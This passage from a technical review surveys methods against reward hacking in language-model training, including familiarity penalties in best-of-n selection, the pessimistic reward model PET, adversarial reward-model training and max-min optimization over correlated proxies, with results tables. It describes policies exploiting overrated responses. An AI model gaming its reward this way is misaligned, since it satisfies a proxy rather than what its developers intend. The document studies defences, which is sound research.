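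*From Curiosity to Caution* modifies the selection stage of best-of-n. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on responses that the policy wrote to a set of training problems. It then uses the network's squared prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a new response is. "Caution" subtracts this error from the reward, whereas curiosity methods in reinforcement learning add it to encourage exploration.

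The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates per problem. The predictor trained only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates and, in parentheses, the best percentage at any number of candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
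| Familiarity alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

Because an answer key supplied the true reward, this is strong evidence that the penalty curbs hacking at equal optimization pressure. On the two less familiar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best.

Format may explain part of the gain. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't follow the instruction to put the final number after a special marker. If grading depends on the marker, a rule that rejects unusual formats would raise accuracy without selecting better reasoning.

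The predictor also has to be imperfect. Larger predictors matched the activations more closely but selected slightly fewer correct answers, probably because they predicted unfamiliar responses well too. The predictor trains on the policy's responses, right or wrong, so the policy's frequent mistakes count as familiar. If the reward model overrates one of these mistakes, the penalty does little to stop it.

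### Retraining the reward model against its exploits

Another approach is to find the responses that a reward model overrates and lower their scores before policy training begins. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. At each step, the current reward model picks the best of 64 responses. Training then lowers that response's score relative to a reference response, while keeping the model's predictions of the raters' choices accurate. The objective is

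minimize over r: V_r(best-of-n) − V_r(reference) + β · loss(r)

where V_r is the average score under reward model r, and the loss measures how badly r predicts the recorded choices. Their setting of β = 10 means that lowering the winner's lead by one point is worthwhile as long as the loss rises by less than 0.1.

PET doesn't need reward models to disagree. If C's high score comes from extrapolating beyond the comparisons, PET can lower it without much reducing prediction accuracy. But the score stays high if raters consistently preferred answers like C, because lowering it would increase the loss. PET's guarantee therefore assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward, that the reward model can represent that reward, and that the data cover the policy used for comparison.

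Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 32-billion-parameter language model to compare each policy's summaries with human ones. The table gives the policies' win rates, with their KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

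Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model led to severe hacking. Training against the pessimistic one did not, even though the policy moved very far from the reference policy. But the best pessimistic policy did hardly better than ordinary training with a KL penalty, so on this task PET mostly served as a substitute for the penalty. PET had a clearer advantage in a movie-review task, where a sentiment classifier supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. The pessimistic policy's reviews had a 98.3% likelihood of positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a KL penalty.

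In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a separate policy, which starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to search for responses that a target reward model overrates. A second reward model helps identify responses outside the range where the target is reliable. Training the target on these responses as bad examples can correct errors that no rater had seen.

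Their targets included three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model served as the second model for the smallest and the largest. The search therefore depends on a difference between two reward models, much as an ensemble does. If both overrate an answer, comparing them does not reveal the error. The two largest models belong to Nvidia's Nemotron series, which makes shared errors more likely.

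### A wider set of possible rewards

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to maximize its average reward under the worst-case reward function among all those that have a given correlation with the proxy. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they measure this correlation on the behaviour of a reference policy.

The worst function has a closed form. Let P be the proxy reward, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let every possible true reward R have the same scale. If their correlation is ρ, then

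R = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · U

where U is any function with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with P. Let L be the number of times more often the trained policy takes an action in a given state than the reference policy does, and let m be the trained policy's average proxy reward. L splits into

L = 1 + mP + e

where e is the part of the change in behaviour that is unrelated to the proxy. The trained policy's average true reward is the reference policy's average of L · R, which equals ρm + √(1 − ρ²) · E[eU]. The adversary minimizes this by making U proportional to −e. It assigns low rewards to behaviour that has become more common than the proxy alone would explain. The worst-case reward is

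ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

where χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy.

Suppose ρ = 0.4 and two policies both raise the proxy by two standard deviations. If the first has a χ² of 4.25, its true reward must rise by at least 0.34 standard deviations. If the second has a χ² of 8, its true reward could fall by 1.03 standard deviations, because it has changed more behaviour that the proxy doesn't measure.

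Unlike an ensemble, the correlated set includes functions that give C a very low reward, although no trained reward model does. An ensemble contains a few reward functions that fit the same comparisons, and even members with different pretraining share errors. Suppose the reference policy gives an overrated answer 2% of the time and the proxy scores it two standard deviations above average. For a policy that always gives this answer, χ² is 49, so with ρ = 0.4 the worst-case reward is −5.3. If the reference policy gives the answer only 0.01% of the time, the worst case is −91.

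The protection is much weaker for flaws that are already common. If half of the reference policy's answers sound too confident, a policy that always sounds that way can have a χ² of 1. The second term then subtracts at most 0.92, so a policy could still benefit from a shared bias toward confidence.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in five environments:

- the traffic simulator with speed as the proxy for short commutes
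- a pandemic simulator where the proxy leaves out political costs
- an insulin task where the proxy counts the expected cost to the patient instead of the health risk from blood sugar
- a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler
- a language-model task with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward

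They compared it with ORPO, the *Correlated Proxies* method that subtracts a χ²-based penalty from the proxy reward. The worst-case columns use standard deviations and leave out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits.

| Environment | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
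| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Unlike ORPO, the max-min policies beat the reference policy in all five environments. ORPO earned a higher true reward than the max-min policies in three of them, but its procedure uses the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which developers normally can't do. In the language-model task, an ensemble reached 16.12, lower than both max-min and ORPO.

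Despite large improvements in the worst case, every max-min policy in the table still has a worst case below 0. Leaving the reference policy unchanged would give a worst case of exactly 0, because every reward function in the set averages 0 under that policy. By the method's own standard, training therefore made the policies worse than the reference policy, even though their true reward rose. The formula also needs an accurate estimate of L, which comes from a separate network. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, that network flagged no unfamiliar behaviour for any policy, possibly because it failed to recognize rare events.

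A variant restricts the set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst cases in this smaller set are less extreme, and the true reward rose to −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic task. The restriction is safe only if the list of features is complete. In the pandemic task, the policy's worst-case reward was 0.65 with the features in the proxy but −0.17 when the evaluation also included political costs.

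### Good responses that pessimism rejects

All of these methods lower the reward of unusual or poorly supported responses, some of which are excellent. A brilliant answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 responses would also get the worst-case reward of −91 above.

The same problem arises with an ensemble. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a true reward of 9, and the five reward models score it 11, 10, 9, 3 and 7. The table compares D with the ordinary answer A and the disputed exploit B.

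| Response | Mean | CVaR at 0.6 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.4 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 9 |

At level 0.4, the tail rule rejects both B and D in favor of A. If only A and D are available, choosing A lowers the true reward from 9 to 6. At level 0.5, the rule rejects B and keeps D, but only because D's two lowest scores are each a point higher than B's. If D had the same scores as B, the rule could not separate them at any level.

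Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on how often disputed responses are good. If a fraction q of them are like D and the rest are like B, choosing one gives an average true reward of 1 + 8q. Choosing A gives 6, so pessimism raises the average only if q is below 62.5%. This fraction can differ between tasks. Creative writing may have many good answers that reward models disagree on, while a request for a well-known fact probably has few.

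Experiments have measured losses from excess pessimism. Adding a KL penalty to PET's pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to too much pessimism. The KL penalty kept the policy within 12 nats of the reference policy, although good summaries existed much further away. In AdvPO's comparison on summaries, a separate penalty on each response lost to a less pessimistic penalty on the policy as a whole by 30% to 67%, though the winning method also used reference answers.

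Liu, Sun and Zheng provide the broadest measurements, because they trained policies at many values of ρ. A low ρ makes training more pessimistic because it allows reward functions that are only weakly related to the proxy. The table gives the true reward.

| ρ | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
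| 0.4 | −733 | −19.2 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

At ρ = 0.1, every policy did worse than the reference. Excessive caution may be part of the reason, but training must also have failed to find the best policy for the objective, because a perfectly cautious policy would copy the reference and match its reward. Too little pessimism also did harm in the traffic and tomato tasks, and no value of ρ in the table beat the reference in every task.

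### Choosing the degree of pessimism

A developer can't use the learned reward to decide how pessimistic to be, since its errors are the reason for the pessimism. *From Curiosity to Caution* varied the weight of its penalty on GSM8K, where an answer key was available. With 512 candidates, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. Weights of 0.6 and above all gave about 80%, so the weight didn't have to be exact. But on some other benchmarks the penalty alone worked best, and a developer without an answer key couldn't have known to change the weight for them.

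Miao and colleagues tune their method with a statistical test that needs no true reward. If latent vectors follow a normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution. The test measures the proportion of responses that lie farther out than 99% of ordinary responses would. A sharp rise in this proportion during training is a warning to stop or to strengthen the penalty. Because the test detects only whether responses are unusual, it would raise an alarm about many responses like D but miss an exploit that resembles the original policy's answers. A low proportion is also weak evidence that the penalty works, because the penalty directly reduces the same distance.

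For max-min training, Liu, Sun and Zheng chose ρ mainly by the worst-case reward of the finished policy. This method favors high values of ρ, because a higher ρ usually makes the set smaller and its worst case less severe. In the insulin task, they chose 0.9 and got a true reward of −48.2 thousand, while 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand.

They also suggest estimating ρ directly by collecting true-reward labels for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. With 100 labelled examples and a measured correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55, and with 1,000 it runs from 0.35 to 0.45. A cautious developer could use the lower end of the interval. Because the sample involves only ordinary behaviour, it is practical to collect but will contain few of the rare responses that optimization can make common.
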